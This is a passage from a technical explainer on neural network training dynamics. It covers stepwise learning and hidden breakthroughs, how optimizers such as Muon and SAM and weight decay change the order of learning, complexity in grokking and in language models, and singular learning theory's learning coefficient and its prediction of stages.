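A small calculation shows how the steps disappear. Suppose skill k has relative frequency 1/k², every skill starts at strength 0.000001 and has a target strength of 1, and the skills do not interfere with one another. The strength w of skill k then obeys dw/dt = 2w(1 − w)/k², and the skill contributes (1 − w)²/(2k²) to the loss.

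| Skill | Half learned at time | Next skill half learned | Share of the remaining loss it removes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.9 | 300% later | 61% |
| 3 | 62 | 78% later | 28% |
| 10 | 691 | 21% later | 10% |
| 100 | 69,000 | 2% later | 1% |

The first few skills produce visible steps. A skill's rise from 10% to 90% takes about a third of its waiting time, so from the sixth skill on, the next one begins to rise before the current one has finished. The later steps are also small. Their sum falls roughly in proportion to 1/√t, a smooth power law, even though every skill has its own long plateau.

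The same skill frequencies can give the same power law without any steps. If each skill has one weight instead of two, the weight follows dw/dt = (1 − w)/k² and the skill improves from the start. Over long times the total loss still falls like 1/√t, but it is about a quarter as high. Atanasov, Meterez and colleagues also found power-law curves in image networks trained in the lazy regime, with a slope that kernel theory can predict. A smooth power-law loss curve in a language model is therefore not evidence for or against hidden steps. Testing for them requires measuring the loss on individual skills instead of the average.

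Overlapping steps also need not mean that each new piece is more complex than the last. In the model of the parity tasks, frequency determines the order in which skills are learned, so a later skill may be no harder than an earlier one, even though the number of learned skills grows.

### Looking for steps beneath a smooth curve

Biderman and colleagues cite a known example of sudden change in language models, the induction heads studied by Olsson and colleagues in 2022. These attention heads find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what followed it, and they form abruptly, early in training. Researchers have also used the LLC to divide the training of transformers into stages. The question is whether such events are exceptions or whether averaging hides many more.

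*Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* (Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra, 2025) introduces a method to search for such steps. The method splits each change in the loss by token and by the direction in which the weights moved. It uses the directions in which the loss has the highest curvature at various points in training. It then groups tokens whose loss along one direction changes in a similar way over time.

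The first test used a transformer with 9 million parameters that learned to add three-digit numbers. Grouping tokens by their ordinary loss curves separated the digit positions but did not isolate the skill of carrying a one to the next column. Even in the purest group, only 51% of the tokens involved a carry. When the loss was split by direction, the share in one group reached 97%. About 36% of these groups had their turning point after step 1,000, when the average loss was already flat, compared with none of the groups based on ordinary loss curves.

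The researchers then trained a three-layer model with 40 million parameters on English Wikipedia. Of the 26 directions they kept, 22 had at least one group of tokens with a simple grammatical description. One group was places where the next word was "to" or "from" after the first clause of a sentence. This group's loss changed suddenly along one direction, while its ordinary loss curve stayed smooth. Along another direction, two groups of similar noun phrases moved in opposite ways, so a worsening in one cancelled part of the improvement in the other. Averages can therefore hide changes that cancel each other as well as changes that overlap.

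This is direct evidence that a smooth loss curve can hide more abrupt changes when a model trains on natural text, but it has limits. The formula that dates a breakthrough picks the moment of greatest acceleration, and even a gentle curve has such a moment. The count of hidden breakthroughs is therefore based on when changes happen, not how sharp they are, and the evidence for sharpness comes from the plotted curves. The method also discards directions and tokens whose loss increases overall. Kangaslahti and colleagues did not measure rank or any other form of network complexity, so we can't tell from their results whether the model passes near saddles or uses more effective units after each change.

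The model is also far smaller than the language models in common use. Applying the method to larger models would require frequent snapshots of the weights and a less compute-intensive way to choose the directions, since the current one uses second derivatives of the loss. Tracking the rank of the weight changes in the same run would then show whether the hidden drops and the gradual growth in rank found in GPT-2 are parts of one process.

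## When do the steps vanish, or does complexity fall?

Theorems about step-like training typically assume small starting weights, updates proportional to the gradient and no penalty on large weights. Changing the first two conditions can remove the plateaus. Adding a penalty can make a network simpler during training.

### Large or unequal starting weights

In the lazy regime, the weights start so large that a tiny relative change can fit the data. The network therefore behaves like a linear model in its parameters. With squared error and gradient flow, the loss of such a model is a sum of decaying exponentials, plus a constant if the fit is imperfect. This sum always falls fastest at the start, so it cannot have a plateau followed by a drop.

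A large imbalance λ = a² − b² between the two layers also makes all modes start at once, as the equation for a single mode showed. Dominé and colleagues proved that the learned fraction of each mode then approaches 1 − e^(−|λ|t), whatever its singular value. With λ = 20 (weights of about 4.5 in one layer and almost zero in the other), the target's three modes, with singular values 4, 2 and 1, all reach half strength at about t = 0.035. From a small balanced start, they reach it at t = 1.90, 3.63 and 6.91.

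Dominé and colleagues also trained linear networks on a hierarchy of living things. At λ = 0, the similarities between items matched the hierarchy in both layers. With a large imbalance, all items were equally different from one another in the layer with large weights, and only the layer with small weights reflected the hierarchy.

However, large weights do not always keep a network lazy. If a network has fewer hidden neurons than inputs and its first-layer weights are large, the first layer may not pass on the input directions the target needs. Training then starts out lazy, but the first layer has to turn towards those directions later. In non-linear networks, second-layer weights much larger than those in the first layer can even speed up feature learning.

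### An optimizer that discards the size of the gradient

Gradient descent slows down near a saddle because the gradient there is small. Muon, an optimizer introduced in 2024, makes the size of each step largely independent of the size of the gradient. It averages recent gradients for a weight matrix, keeps the singular directions of the result and sets all the nonzero singular values to about 1. If the gradient has singular values 100 and 0.01, gradient descent moves the weights 10,000 times as far along the first direction as along the second, while Muon moves them about equally far along both.

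Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath (2026), in *To Use or not to Use Muon*, analysed a simplified version that uses only the current gradient and makes its nonzero singular values exactly 1. In an aligned two-layer linear network, both weights of every unfinished mode then grow at speed 1, whatever the mode's singular value. From a balanced start, the strength of a mode is

w(t) = (√w₀ + t)²

until it reaches its target s, at a time close to √s. For the target above and w₀ = 10⁻⁶, all three modes have strength 0.25 at time 0.5 and strength 1 at time 1. The weakest mode is then complete, the next finishes at 1.41 and the strongest at 2. The loss starts at 10.5 and passes 8.8, 5.0 and 2.0 on its way to zero, with no plateau. All the modes grow together from the start, so there is no stage at which the network computes a rank-one or rank-two version of the target. Making the starting weights even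 smaller hardly changes the curve.

Dragutinović and colleagues proved that the heads of a simplified linear attention model likewise all grow together, whereas under gradient flow they activate one at a time.

They then tested full Muon on non-linear networks, including a convolutional network that learned to classify handwritten digits. Each training image also had a bright pixel whose position identified the digit. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which computes each gradient from a small random batch of examples, relied on the digit's shape for a long time, while Muon began to use the pixel earlier. When the researchers made the pixel brighter, SGD learned it first and Muon did better on images without it, so learning the strongest feature first helps only if that feature is the useful one.

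In another experiment, a two-layer transformer learned to count around a cycle of eight numbers in steps of 1, 2, 3, −1 or −3. After training with SGD, it could also count in steps of −2, which it had not seen in training, almost as well as in steps of 2, but after training with Muon it did this poorly. The SGD solution was effectively low-rank and relied mostly on one head, while the Muon solution used both heads more equally.

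### Small batches restore the order

Jacobs and Burkholz (2026), in *From Parallel to Sequential*, showed that noise from small batches can bring back sequential learning. In the simplified version of Muon, a mode moves up or down according to the sign of its remaining error, s − w. Noise flips this sign more often when the error is small. If the noise has a standard deviation of 10, the sign is correct 54% of the time for an error of 1 and 58% for an error of 2. The average steps are then 0.08 and 0.16 of a full step, roughly proportional to the error, as in gradient descent.

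With strong noise and two layers, the average strength of a mode follows, up to a change of time scale,

dw/dt = √w(s − w).

For gradient flow, w replaces √w. The table shows how far the two weaker modes have progressed when the strongest mode reaches 90% of its final strength, using these equations with the same target and start.

| Training method | Mode with s = 2 | Mode with s = 1 |
|---|---|---|
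| Gradient flow | 0.3% | 0.01% |
| Simplified Muon, no noise | 100% | 100% |
| Simplified Muon, strong noise | 74% | 52% |

With two layers, noise therefore restores the order but not the plateaus. With L layers, the factor √w becomes w^(1 − 1/L), which gets closer to w as L grows. Simulations with 20 layers showed clearly sequential learning. When Jacobs and Burkholz trained on real batches in a matrix reconstruction task, the delays between modes were longer than the two-layer theory predicts. They suggest this is because the theory assumes equal noise in all directions, while real batch noise has low rank. The theory also requires the noise to shrink with the loss.

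Their evidence from larger networks comes from the end of training, so it does not show whether the effective rank grew in steps. In a vision transformer trained on ImageNet, smaller batches gave a lower effective rank. The effective rank of the product of the query and key matrices was about 42% higher with the largest batches than with the smallest. In a language model with 162 million parameters, quadrupling the batch size raised the total effective rank by only 0.6%.

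Batch noise is not always enough, either. Dragutinović and colleagues trained a linear network with seven input formats and seven output formats on some of the possible pairings. Even with batches, simplified Muon memorized the pairings separately, while SGD found a shared rank-four solution that also worked for new pairings.

### Sharpness-aware minimization

Sharpness-aware minimization (SAM) is designed to find flat regions of the loss. At each step it moves the weights a distance ρ uphill, computes the gradient there, and uses that gradient to update the original weights. *Minor First, Major Last* (Moon, Si and Yun, 2026) studies SAM in diagonal linear networks trained for classification. Its simplest dataset is a single example with two features, of strength 1 and 2.

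Suppose that the network has two layers with equal positive weights. By their equations, the weight on a feature of strength μ then grows at the relative rate

μ(1 − ρμ/N),

where N is the length of the gradient after dividing out a factor common to all the weights. The uphill move holds back the stronger feature more. When N is between ρ and 2ρ, the weaker feature grows while the stronger one shrinks. Between 2ρ and 3ρ both grow, but the weaker one grows faster. As the weights get larger, N passes 3ρ and the stronger feature takes over. The network can thus rely on the weaker feature first and the stronger one later, the reverse of the order under gradient descent.

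A variant of SAM that shifts every weight by the same amount ρ can reverse the order permanently. In a three-layer network where a feature's weights start at the same value α in every layer, the feature with the largest μ(α − ρ) dominates, provided its α is above ρ. Suppose ρ = 1, the weaker feature has μ = 1 and α = 1.3, and the stronger one has μ = 2 and α = 1.1. The scores are then 0.3 and 0.2, so the weaker feature dominates. Gradient descent corresponds to ρ = 0, where the scores are 1.3 and 2.2 and the stronger feature dominates. With only one layer, SAM and gradient descent end up favouring the same direction.

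Moon and colleagues saw the same behaviour in simulations with finite steps and several data points. Their theory covers a classification loss under which the weights can grow without limit, so it describes which feature dominates at what time but doesn't address whether the loss has plateaus.

### Weight decay and one-way jumps to lower rank

Weight decay adds a penalty to the loss, here κ times the sum of the squared weights. Its effect on a weak mode depends on depth. In a balanced linear network with L layers, the data make a singular value σ grow at the rate Lσ^(2 − 2/L)g, where g is the downhill slope for that mode, and weight decay shrinks it at the rate 2κLσ. At depth two both rates are proportional to σ, so even a very small mode grows if g is larger than 2κ. At depth three the growth rate is proportional to σ^(4/3), which is much smaller than σ when σ is tiny, so a mode below a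 certain size always shrinks, even if fitting the data requires it. Weight decay thus turns the saddle at the origin of a deep network into a local minimum, and a network that starts too close to it never leaves.

Wang and Jacot (2023) proved in *Implicit bias of SGD in $L_2$-regularized linear DNNs* that this asymmetry lets SGD jump from high to low rank but not back. They studied matrix completion in linear networks with more than two layers, where each step uses one randomly chosen observed entry. By chance, SGD may draw entries from only a few columns for a long time. Weight decay then erases the other columns, and the lost modes are too small to recover. For any r ≥ 1, if the penalty and step size are small enough, SGD eventually reaches a region around the solutions of rank r or less and never leaves it.

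The main example is the matrix with rows (1, ?) and (0.25, 1). Filling in the missing entry with 4 gives a rank-one matrix. For a three-layer network that fits the visible entries exactly, the penalty is 3κ times the sum of the singular values, each raised to the power 2/3. The penalty is 7.9κ for the rank-one solution and 5.9κ for the best rank-two solution, where the missing entry is about 0.5. When κ is small, a jump to rank one therefore raises the total loss. The jumps go toward lower rank because of the noise and the trap at low rank, not because the loss is lowest there.

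In one run with a large penalty and learning rate, the network jumped to rank one after about 2,000 steps. Wang and Jacot copied the network at different times and trained the copies with a small penalty and learning rate. Copies made after the jump filled the gap correctly, but those made before it did not. On a harder version with 0.1 in place of 0.25, all five four-layer networks jumped within 5,000 steps, but none of the five three-layer networks did.

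The theorem guarantees an eventual jump, but the wait can be extremely long. The guaranteed route requires roughly 1/(κη) consecutive draws from the same column, where η is the learning rate. At the first run's settings, that is about 50 draws, which has a probability of around 10⁻¹⁵, so the jump in that run must have taken an easier route. At the gentler settings used for the copies, the guaranteed route would require about 50,000 draws. The proof also assumes that each draw is independent, whereas training normally goes through a shuffled dataset. Given unlimited time, the network falls to rank one or lower, even if the data require a higher rank.

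### The rise and fall of complexity in grokking

In grokking, a network fits its training data early but begins to answer new examples correctly only much later. In *The Complexity Dynamics of Grokking*, DeMoss, Sapora and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers on arithmetic modulo 113, using 20% or 30% of the possible equations. To measure complexity, they lowered the rank of the weight matrices and rounded their entries as far as they could without changing the training loss by more than a fixed tolerance. They then compressed the result with an ordinary file compressor, and the size of the compressed file gives an upper bound on the network's complexity.

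The file size rose while the networks memorized the training data and fell as they began to generalize to new examples. The networks already fitted the training data by then, so this fall in complexity did not depend on a further large drop in the training loss. Without regularization (weight decay or a similar pressure towards simplicity), the file size typically stayed high and the networks did not generalize.

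The effective rank of the weight matrices also fell during generalization. This is less surprising with the regularizer that penalizes effective rank directly, but rank fell with ordinary weight decay too. The compression results depended heavily on how the researchers first simplified the weights. When they compressed the raw weights, the file size hardly changed during training, because most of it came from random detail. When they rounded the weights without lowering the rank, the rise and fall in complexity did not appear in some of the runs with weight decay.

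*Grokking as Compression* (2023) found a similar decline with another measure, the linear mapping number, which roughly counts the distinct linear maps a network applies to its inputs. This number fell between memorization and generalization on three tasks. On one of them, which combined pairs of binary numbers, it rose briefly after generalization before falling again. The LLC also falls during some stages of transformer training, and singular learning theory explains such falls through the free energy.

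A network may need more complexity to find a solution than to represent it. *Representation Complexity Along Learning Trajectories* (Singh, De Llanza and Buckley, 2026) studies this for parity, the task of telling whether an odd or even number of k hidden input variables are negative. Once training has identified those variables, a number of neurons proportional to k is enough, however many inputs there are. To find them among D variables, the network needs enough variety in its neurons' responses for the gradient to reveal the target. In the paper's model, the number of independent responses times the number of fresh examples must be at least about D^(k−1), ignoring constants and logarithms. For D = 100 and k = 3, that means about 100 independent responses with 100 examples, or only a few with 10,000. This could explain why complexity might rise and later fall, but the theorem concerns the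 variety available at the start of training and does not prove that training follows such a path.

### Representation rank in language models

Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, measured the effective rank of internal representations in OLMo-2 and Pythia models with up to 12 billion parameters. Effective rank here measures how evenly the vectors for the last token of each text spread over different directions. It collapsed while the learning rate was ramping up, then grew two- to threefold, and later shrank again. The loss fell almost steadily throughout.

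The models got better at reproducing short word sequences from the training data while the rank grew, and their accuracy on factual questions improved mostly while it shrank. Li, Agrawal and colleagues describe these links as mainly correlational. In the largest OLMo-2 model they tracked, the rank may have begun to grow and shrink again late in training.

They also reproduced the pattern in a small linear model trained with cross-entropy, the usual loss for predicting the next token. The final contraction occurred only when some tokens were more common than others and the model had fewer internal dimensions than tokens. With squared error instead, the effective rank rose and levelled off without falling. Most proofs that rank rises use squared error, so the language-model results do not contradict them.

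*Logic Before Language* (2026) reports the same early rise and later fall in another language model, though the timing differs between layers. But *NITP* (2026), which measured the vectors for all the tokens in a batch instead of only the last one in each text, found a rapid collapse with no recovery under standard training. The rise and fall is not universal and may depend on the model and on which vectors researchers measure.

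The starting weights may matter too. Song, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A phase diagram for training and inference in language models*, measured how many directions the token vectors within a document vary along. In the later layers of eight trained models, this number was typically about 117. In untrained networks, it mostly fell from layer to layer if the random weights were small and rose if they were large. Training could therefore raise or lower the number, depending on the starting weights.

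A lower effective rank also does not show that a language model computes something simpler. When Li, Agrawal and colleagues kept only the ten strongest directions in Pythia-1B, its accuracy on science questions fell from 84% to 23%. Removing those ten directions had almost no effect, so the weaker directions carried much of the useful information. *Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models* (2026) similarly reports that models with nearly the same loss could have very different effective ranks in the matrix that turns representations into token predictions.

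### Conditions for rising complexity

The claim that complexity rises from one plateau to the next therefore depends on several conditions. The network must start near zero, or near another saddle with too few effective units to fit the data. Its updates must preserve differences in the size of the gradient, as gradient descent with small steps does. Some difference in the data or the starting weights must also let one new piece grow well before the others. The claim covers the period when the network is still fitting its training data and weight decay is too weak to erase what it has learned. It concerns rank or effective units, not every measure of the network's representations, and the evidence is strongest for squared error. Even under these conditions, complexity need not rise at every step, because a new piece can replace an earlier one, as in Pesme and Flammarion's example with two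 coefficients.

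## How does singular learning theory define complexity, and why does it predict stages?

Rank and effective units each suit particular architectures, but singular learning theory offers one definition of complexity that applies to all of them. Sumio Watanabe developed the theory in the 2000s for Bayesian learning in models with redundant parameters. Its theorems therefore describe what happens as data accumulate, not how gradient descent changes the parameters during training.

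### Bayesian learning

Gradient descent follows a single setting of the weights. Bayesian learning considers every setting at once and spreads a total probability of 1 over them. The prior φ(w) is the spread before any data arrive. The posterior is the spread after n examples, and it is proportional to

φ(w) · e^(−nL(w)),

where L(w) is the average loss on those examples. The loss must be the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct answer. If the answers contain normally distributed noise with variance one, this is half the squared error plus a constant.

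Suppose two parameter settings have equal prior density and the loss of one is 0.01 lower. The posterior density at the better setting is 2.7 times as high as at the other after 100 examples, and 22,000 times as high after 1,000. But the probability of a region also depends on its volume, so a large region of fairly good settings can be more probable than a small region of better ones until there are enough examples.

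### Why neural networks are singular

*The Local Learning Coefficient* (Lau, Furman and colleagues, 2023) follows Watanabe in calling a model regular if it meets two conditions. Different parameters must give different predictions, and every small change in the parameters must change the predictions to first order (technically, the Fisher information matrix must be positive definite everywhere). All other models are singular.

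The two-parameter network that returns abx fails both conditions. The settings a = 2, b = 0.5 and a = 4, b = 0.25 compute the same function, and at a = b = 0, small changes to a or b have no first-order effect on the function. Larger networks have more kinds of redundancy. For example, swapping two hidden neurons leaves the function unchanged, and wide networks can have redundant units, which give them the critical points of narrower networks.

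In a regular model, the loss is shaped like a bowl around the best parameters. As the number of training examples n grows, the posterior narrows smoothly around those parameters and approaches a normal distribution. *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2025) contrasts this with singular models, in which the posterior can shift abruptly from one kind of solution to another.

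### Complexity as a shrinking volume

To compute the local learning coefficient (LLC), take a minimum of the expected loss and draw a ball around it that contains no point with a lower loss. Let V(ε) be the volume of the points in the ball whose loss is less than ε above the minimum. As the tolerance ε shrinks towards zero,

V(ε) ≈ c · ε^λ · (ln(1/ε))^(m − 1).

The exponent λ is the LLC. The multiplicity m, a whole number, has a much weaker effect on the volume. A low LLC means the volume shrinks slowly, so many nearby settings are almost as good as the minimum.

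For the loss w², every w between −√ε and √ε is within the tolerance. This interval has length 2√ε, so the LLC is 1/2. For w⁴, the length is 2ε^(1/4), so the LLC is 1/4.

Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, also considers the loss a²b² on the square where both parameters lie between −1 and 1. The minimum is now a cross made up of the two axes. The loss is below ε wherever |ab| is below √ε, and the area of that set is

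4√ε · (1 + ½ ln(1/ε)).

The LLC is therefore 1/2 again, but the logarithm makes the multiplicity 2. The table shows what share of the interval or square lies within each of two loss tolerances, with an ordinary two-dimensional bowl for comparison.

| Loss | Share within 0.0001 | Share within 0.00000001 | LLC |
|---|---|---|---|
| w² | 1% | 0.01% | 1/2 |
| w⁴ | 10% | 1% | 1/4 |
| a² + b² | 0.008% | 0.0000008% | 1 |
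| a²b² | 5.6% | 0.1% | 1/2, with a logarithm |

A quadratic bowl in d dimensions has an LLC of d/2, so in regular models the LLC is half the number of parameters. In singular models it can be much lower. The losses a² + b² and a²b² each have two parameters, but the volume of parameter space with loss below the first tolerance is about 700 times as large for a²b².

Lau and colleagues also interpret the LLC in terms of bits. They show that if you halve an already small tolerance, you need about λ more bits to specify the remaining region.

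Older measures of flatness use the curvature of the loss, which depends on how the parameters are scaled. Multiplying the incoming weights of a ReLU neuron by 10 and dividing its outgoing weights by 10 changes the curvature but not the function. Lau and colleagues proved that the LLC stays the same under every smooth, invertible change of variables, including this rescaling.

However, a low LLC does not mean that the function itself is simple. Lau and colleagues illustrate this with a model that has one parameter w between 0 and 1 and computes

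w⁸ · f₁(x) + (1 − w⁸) · f₂(x),

where f₁ is the identity function and f₂ is a random lookup table. If the lookup table is the correct answer, the loss near w = 0 grows like w¹⁶, so the LLC is 1/16. If the identity is correct, the loss near w = 1 is an ordinary bowl and the LLC is 1/2. By this measure the lookup table is the simpler solution, because the model has far more settings that nearly produce it.

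This answers part of a criticism Skalse made in 2023. A preference for low LLC cannot by itself explain why neural networks favour simple functions, since "simple" here only means easy for that particular model to express. Lau and colleagues accept this point. They suspect that this kind of simplicity may be closer to the ordinary kind in realistic networks, where the weights work more like a program than a dial between two functions, but they leave the question open.

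### Exact values for linear networks

Linear networks allow a direct comparison between the LLC and rank. The exact coefficients for two layers of weights come from Aoyagi and Watanabe (2005), in *Stochastic Complexities of Reduced Rank Regression in Bayesian Estimation*. The correct answers are a linear map of rank r plus noise, and the network has M inputs, H hidden units and N outputs. In the main case of the formula, as Liu and Suzuki (2024), in *Learning under Singularity*, reproduce it,

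λ = MN/2 − (M + N − H − r)²/8,

plus 1/8 if M + N + H + r is odd. This case requires that M + r is at most N + H, N + r at most M + H, and H + r at most M + N. If H + r is larger than M + N, the coefficient is MN/2.

For a network with three inputs, three hidden units and three outputs, the coefficient is 3.5 for rank 0, 4 for rank 1, and 4.5 for both rank 2 and rank 3. The network has 18 weights, so a regular model of the same size would have a coefficient of 9.

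We can explain the two ends of this sequence by counting conditions on the weights. At rank 3, both weight matrices are invertible, and the nine entries of their product can all vary independently. So nine directions in parameter space raise the loss and the other nine leave the function unchanged, which gives a learning coefficient of 9/2.

At rank 0, the product must be zero. This happens if the first matrix has rank one, which imposes four conditions, and the second matrix sends the first's single output direction to zero, which imposes three more. These seven conditions give an LLC of 7/2. The network can also compute zero with an invertible first matrix and a second matrix of zeros, but that takes nine conditions and gives 9/2. The same function can thus have different LLCs at different weights. The formula gives the lowest, because the volume around those weights shrinks most slowly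 and eventually makes up almost all of the total.

Between rank 2 and rank 3, only the multiplicity changes, from 2 to 1, so the LLC need not rise with every increase in rank. *Singular leaning coefficients and efficiency in learning theory* (Aoyagi, 2025) gives a formula for any number of layers. The next table combines the two formulas for networks with three inputs and three outputs.

| True rank | One layer | Two layers, 3 hidden units | Two layers, 5 or more hidden units | Three layers, 3 units in each hidden layer |
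|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.5 | 3.5 | 4.5 | 3 |
| 1 | 4.5 | 4 | 4.5 | 4 |
| 2 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| 3 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 |

The one-layer network is regular, so its LLC is the same for every rank, which fits its lack of steps under gradient descent. A third layer makes the zero map even simpler relative to the others. But widening the hidden layer of a two-layer network to five units makes the LLC the same for every rank, even though Zhang and colleagues found that extra neurons hardly changed the steps of a linear network under gradient descent. In wide two-layer linear networks, the LLC therefore doesn't reflect the increase in complexity that rank captures. Adding biases doesn't change this, because it raises every LLC by half the number of outputs.

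These numbers are also hard to apply to plateaus, because each coefficient belongs to a network that has already fitted a target of the given rank. A network that plateaus at rank one while learning a rank-three target is at a saddle, with points of lower loss arbitrarily close by. No ball around the saddle meets the condition in the definition above, so the LLC is undefined there.

Exact values are much rarer for non-linear networks. In *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks*, Kurumadani (2026) notes that general formulas are still largely unknown for networks with one hidden layer and smooth activations, and derives upper bounds instead. *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models* (2026) gives an algorithm for finding the exact learning coefficient at the origin for any polynomial in two variables with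 rational coefficients. For larger networks, researchers have to estimate the LLC by sampling nearby weights.

### The free energy formula

A region's unnormalized posterior weight is the integral of φ(w)e^(−nL(w)) over that region. Its free energy is the negative logarithm of this integral, so the region with the lowest free energy has the highest posterior probability.

The LLC enters through the volume of the settings that still count. A setting whose loss is 10/n above the minimum has its density reduced by a factor of e^10, or about 22,000. The integral therefore comes almost entirely from settings within a few multiples of 1/n of the minimum, and their volume is proportional to n^(−λ), apart from logarithms. Multiplying this volume by the density at the minimum, e^(−nL), and taking the negative logarithm gives

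free energy ≈ nL + λ ln n.

Watanabe proved this formula for singular models under conditions on the model and the data. For a regular model, λ is d/2, so the formula becomes the Bayesian information criterion, which statisticians have used since 1978 to compare models.

*Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025) interprets the two terms as the lengths of two parts of a message. The sender first describes a set of weights, then sends n data points in a code based on that network's predictions. The description of the weights has length λ ln n and is sent only once. The code for each data point is shorter when the loss is lower. A more complex network needs a longer description, so it shortens the whole message only if there are enough data points for their shorter codes to make up the difference.

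The formula can be accurate with small samples. Drton and Plummer (2013), in *A Bayesian information criterion for singular models*, tested it on a model that mixes two normal distributions and has three unknown parameters. The predicted coefficient is 1.5 if the data come from two distributions and 0.75 if they come from one. They simulated 200 datasets at each sample size from 50 to 100. On average, the complexity term grew like 1.49 ln n in the first case and 0.81 ln n in the second. Half the parameter count, 1.5, would have been nearly twice the measured coefficient in the second case.

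### Simple first, accurate later

The same comparison applies to different regions of one network's parameter space. For example, an accurate region might have a loss 0.01 lower and an LLC 2 higher than a simple region. This lowers the first term of its free energy by 0.01n and raises the second by 2 ln n, relative to the simple region. The table gives the resulting odds, assuming that the regions differ in nothing else.

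| Examples n | Saving, 0.01n | Extra cost, 2 ln n | Posterior odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.0 | 9.2 | 3,700 to 1 for the simple region |
| 1,000 | 10.0 | 13.8 | 45 to 1 for the simple region |
| 1,457 | 14.6 | 14.6 | even |
| 2,000 | 20.0 | 15.2 | 120 to 1 for the accurate region |
| 3,000 | 30.0 | 16.0 | 1.2 million to 1 for the accurate region |

The accurate region's advantage from lower loss grows in proportion to n, while its penalty for greater complexity grows only logarithmically, so the accurate region is always favored once n is large enough. The switch happens at a critical sample size of about 1,460. *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* calls this process internal model selection, because it resembles a statistician's choice between a small model and a large one but takes place inside a single model.

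The switch is more gradual than the word "jump" suggests. In this example, the odds are 10 to 1 in favor of the simple region at about 1,185 examples and 10 to 1 in favor of the accurate one at about 1,720. If both gaps were ten times larger, the critical sample size would be the same, but the logarithm of the odds would change ten times as fast.

At a switch between regions, the loss gap times n equals the LLC gap times ln n. If the loss falls, the LLC must therefore rise, at least as long as these two terms decide the outcome. If one region has both a lower loss and an LLC no higher than the other's, it dominates at every sample size and no switch occurs. In a regular model, every minimum has the same coefficient, d/2, so the more accurate minimum always dominates. The theory therefore depends on singular models to predict stages.

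With more than two regions, the posterior can pass through several stages. Suppose three regions have LLCs of 2, 4 and 6, and their losses are 0.05, 0.01 and 0 above the best possible loss. The first region dominates up to about 280 examples, the second from then until about 1,460, and the third after that. But if the second region's loss were 0.04 above the best, that region would never dominate, and the posterior would go straight from the first region to the third at about 500 examples. The middle stage appears only if moving from the first region to the second lowers the loss by more per unit of added LLC than moving from the second to the third.

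Chen and colleagues tested such a prediction in a small non-linear network, the toy model of superposition. The network compresses six numbers, only one of which is non-zero at a time, into two and is trained to reconstruct the original six. The weights for each number can be drawn as an arrow in the plane. In one solution, five arrows point to the corners of a regular pentagon and the network does not encode the sixth number. In another, six arrows point to the corners of a hexagon.

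The pentagon has an LLC of 7 and the hexagon 8.5. In the pentagon solution, the sixth number's two weights and one bias can vary without affecting the loss, but the hexagon fixes all three, which adds 1.5 to the LLC. The free energy formula predicts a switch from pentagon to hexagon at about 600 examples. When Chen and colleagues sampled from the posterior, using ten datasets at each sample size, they saw the switch between 600 and 700.

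One variant of the pentagon uses a positive bias to output a constant guess for the sixth number. It has the same LLC as the hexagon, but the hexagon's loss is about a fifth lower, so by the two-term formula this variant should never dominate.

### What the formula leaves out at finite sample sizes

The free energy formula is exact only in the limit of large n, but a critical sample size is finite. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this and say that theory alone may not be able to settle whether the formula is valid in a given range. Their method of sorting the samples into polygons became unreliable below about 400 examples, so the agreement there means little.

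A fuller version of the formula subtracts (m − 1) ln ln n and adds a remainder that stays bounded as n grows. Both can move the switch considerably. In the example with gaps of 0.01 and 2, giving the simple region a multiplicity of 2 delays the switch from about 1,460 to 1,690 examples. The remainder includes the constant c in the volume formula and the prior probability of each region. If these give the simple region 1,000 times the weight of the accurate one, the switch moves from about 1,460 to 2,230 examples. If they give the accurate region 1,000 times the weight instead, it moves to about 580. Drton and Plummer wrote in 2013 that this remainder is generally very hard to estimate for singular models, and that they knew of no successful attempt in statistically relevant cases.

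The timing of the switch also depends on chance, because the posterior depends on the loss over the particular examples drawn. Suppose the accurate region contains the exact truth and the noise is normal with variance one. After 1,457 examples, the accumulated advantage of the accurate region is 14.6 on average, with a standard deviation of about 5.4. A dataset one standard deviation more favourable to the accurate region than average would bring the switch forward to around 940 examples, and one equally unfavourable would delay it to around 2,200. *Recent Advances in Algebraic Geometry and Bayesian Statistics* (2022) includes a further random term in the free energy that does not vanish for large n.

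The coefficient itself can be misleading when data are limited because, as Drton and Plummer point out, it does not change continuously with the true distribution. In a linear network, a singular value of 0.01 adds as much to the true rank as a larger one. But with whitened inputs, leaving it out raises the loss by only 0.00005, which is barely detectable with 10,000 examples. At that sample size, the posterior behaves much as it would if the singular value were zero.

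Watanabe's proof also requires the loss to be analytic, a condition that ReLU networks can violate where a neuron switches on or off. Some of the four-sided solutions in the toy model of superposition lie at such points. Another condition limits how much the loss on individual examples can vary near the best parameters. It holds if the network can represent the true distribution exactly, but Lau and colleagues say it is unclear how reasonable this assumption is for real data.

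n is the number of examples, not the number of training steps. Gradient descent usually works with a fixed dataset, so n stays the same during training, and so does the model's expected place in the table above. Levine calls it a central open question whether the geometry behind the formula also predicts which solutions gradient descent selects.

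## Does the learning coefficient rise when the loss drops?

If gradient descent moves from simpler to more complex solutions in the sense of singular learning theory, the LLC should rise each time the loss drops. Researchers can't calculate the LLC exactly for most networks, so they estimate it at checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved during training. The estimates rise at many drops, but in some runs they fall for long stretches while the loss keeps improving. They also depend on settings the researcher chooses.

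### Disturbing the weights

The estimator that Lau and colleagues introduced in 2023 disturbs the weights of a checkpoint and measures how much the loss rises. A small rise means that many nearby settings work almost as well, so the estimate is low. The procedure goes as follows:

1. Start at the checkpoint w*.
2. Compute the gradient on a random batch of examples and take a small step downhill.
3. Pull the weights slightly back towards w* and add random noise to each of them.
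4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 hundreds or thousands of times and record the loss each time.
5. Subtract the loss at w* from the average recorded loss, and multiply the difference by t = n/ln n, where n is the number of examples.

This noisy walk visits weights w with a density roughly proportional to

e^(−tL(w) − γ|w − w*|²/2),

where γ is the strength of the pull.

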